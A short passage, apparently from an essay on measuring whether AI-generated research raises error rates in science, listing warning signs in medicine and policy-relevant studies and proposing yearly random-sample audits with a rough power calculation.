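- **Experimental biology:** doctors would increasingly prescribe existing drugs on the basis of AI-generated hypotheses, and later trials would find no benefit.
- **Social science and public health:** auditors would find more serious errors in the studies that government documents cite, often after the policy had taken effect.

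Counting retractions alone would be misleading, because fields where researchers search harder for errors will retract more papers. Each year, auditors should instead draw a random sample of results that people have used and check it as thoroughly as in other years. To detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% with 80% power, they would need about 430 results from each year. In observational fields, such an audit could find coding errors and undisclosed choices, but it would miss many false causal claims.
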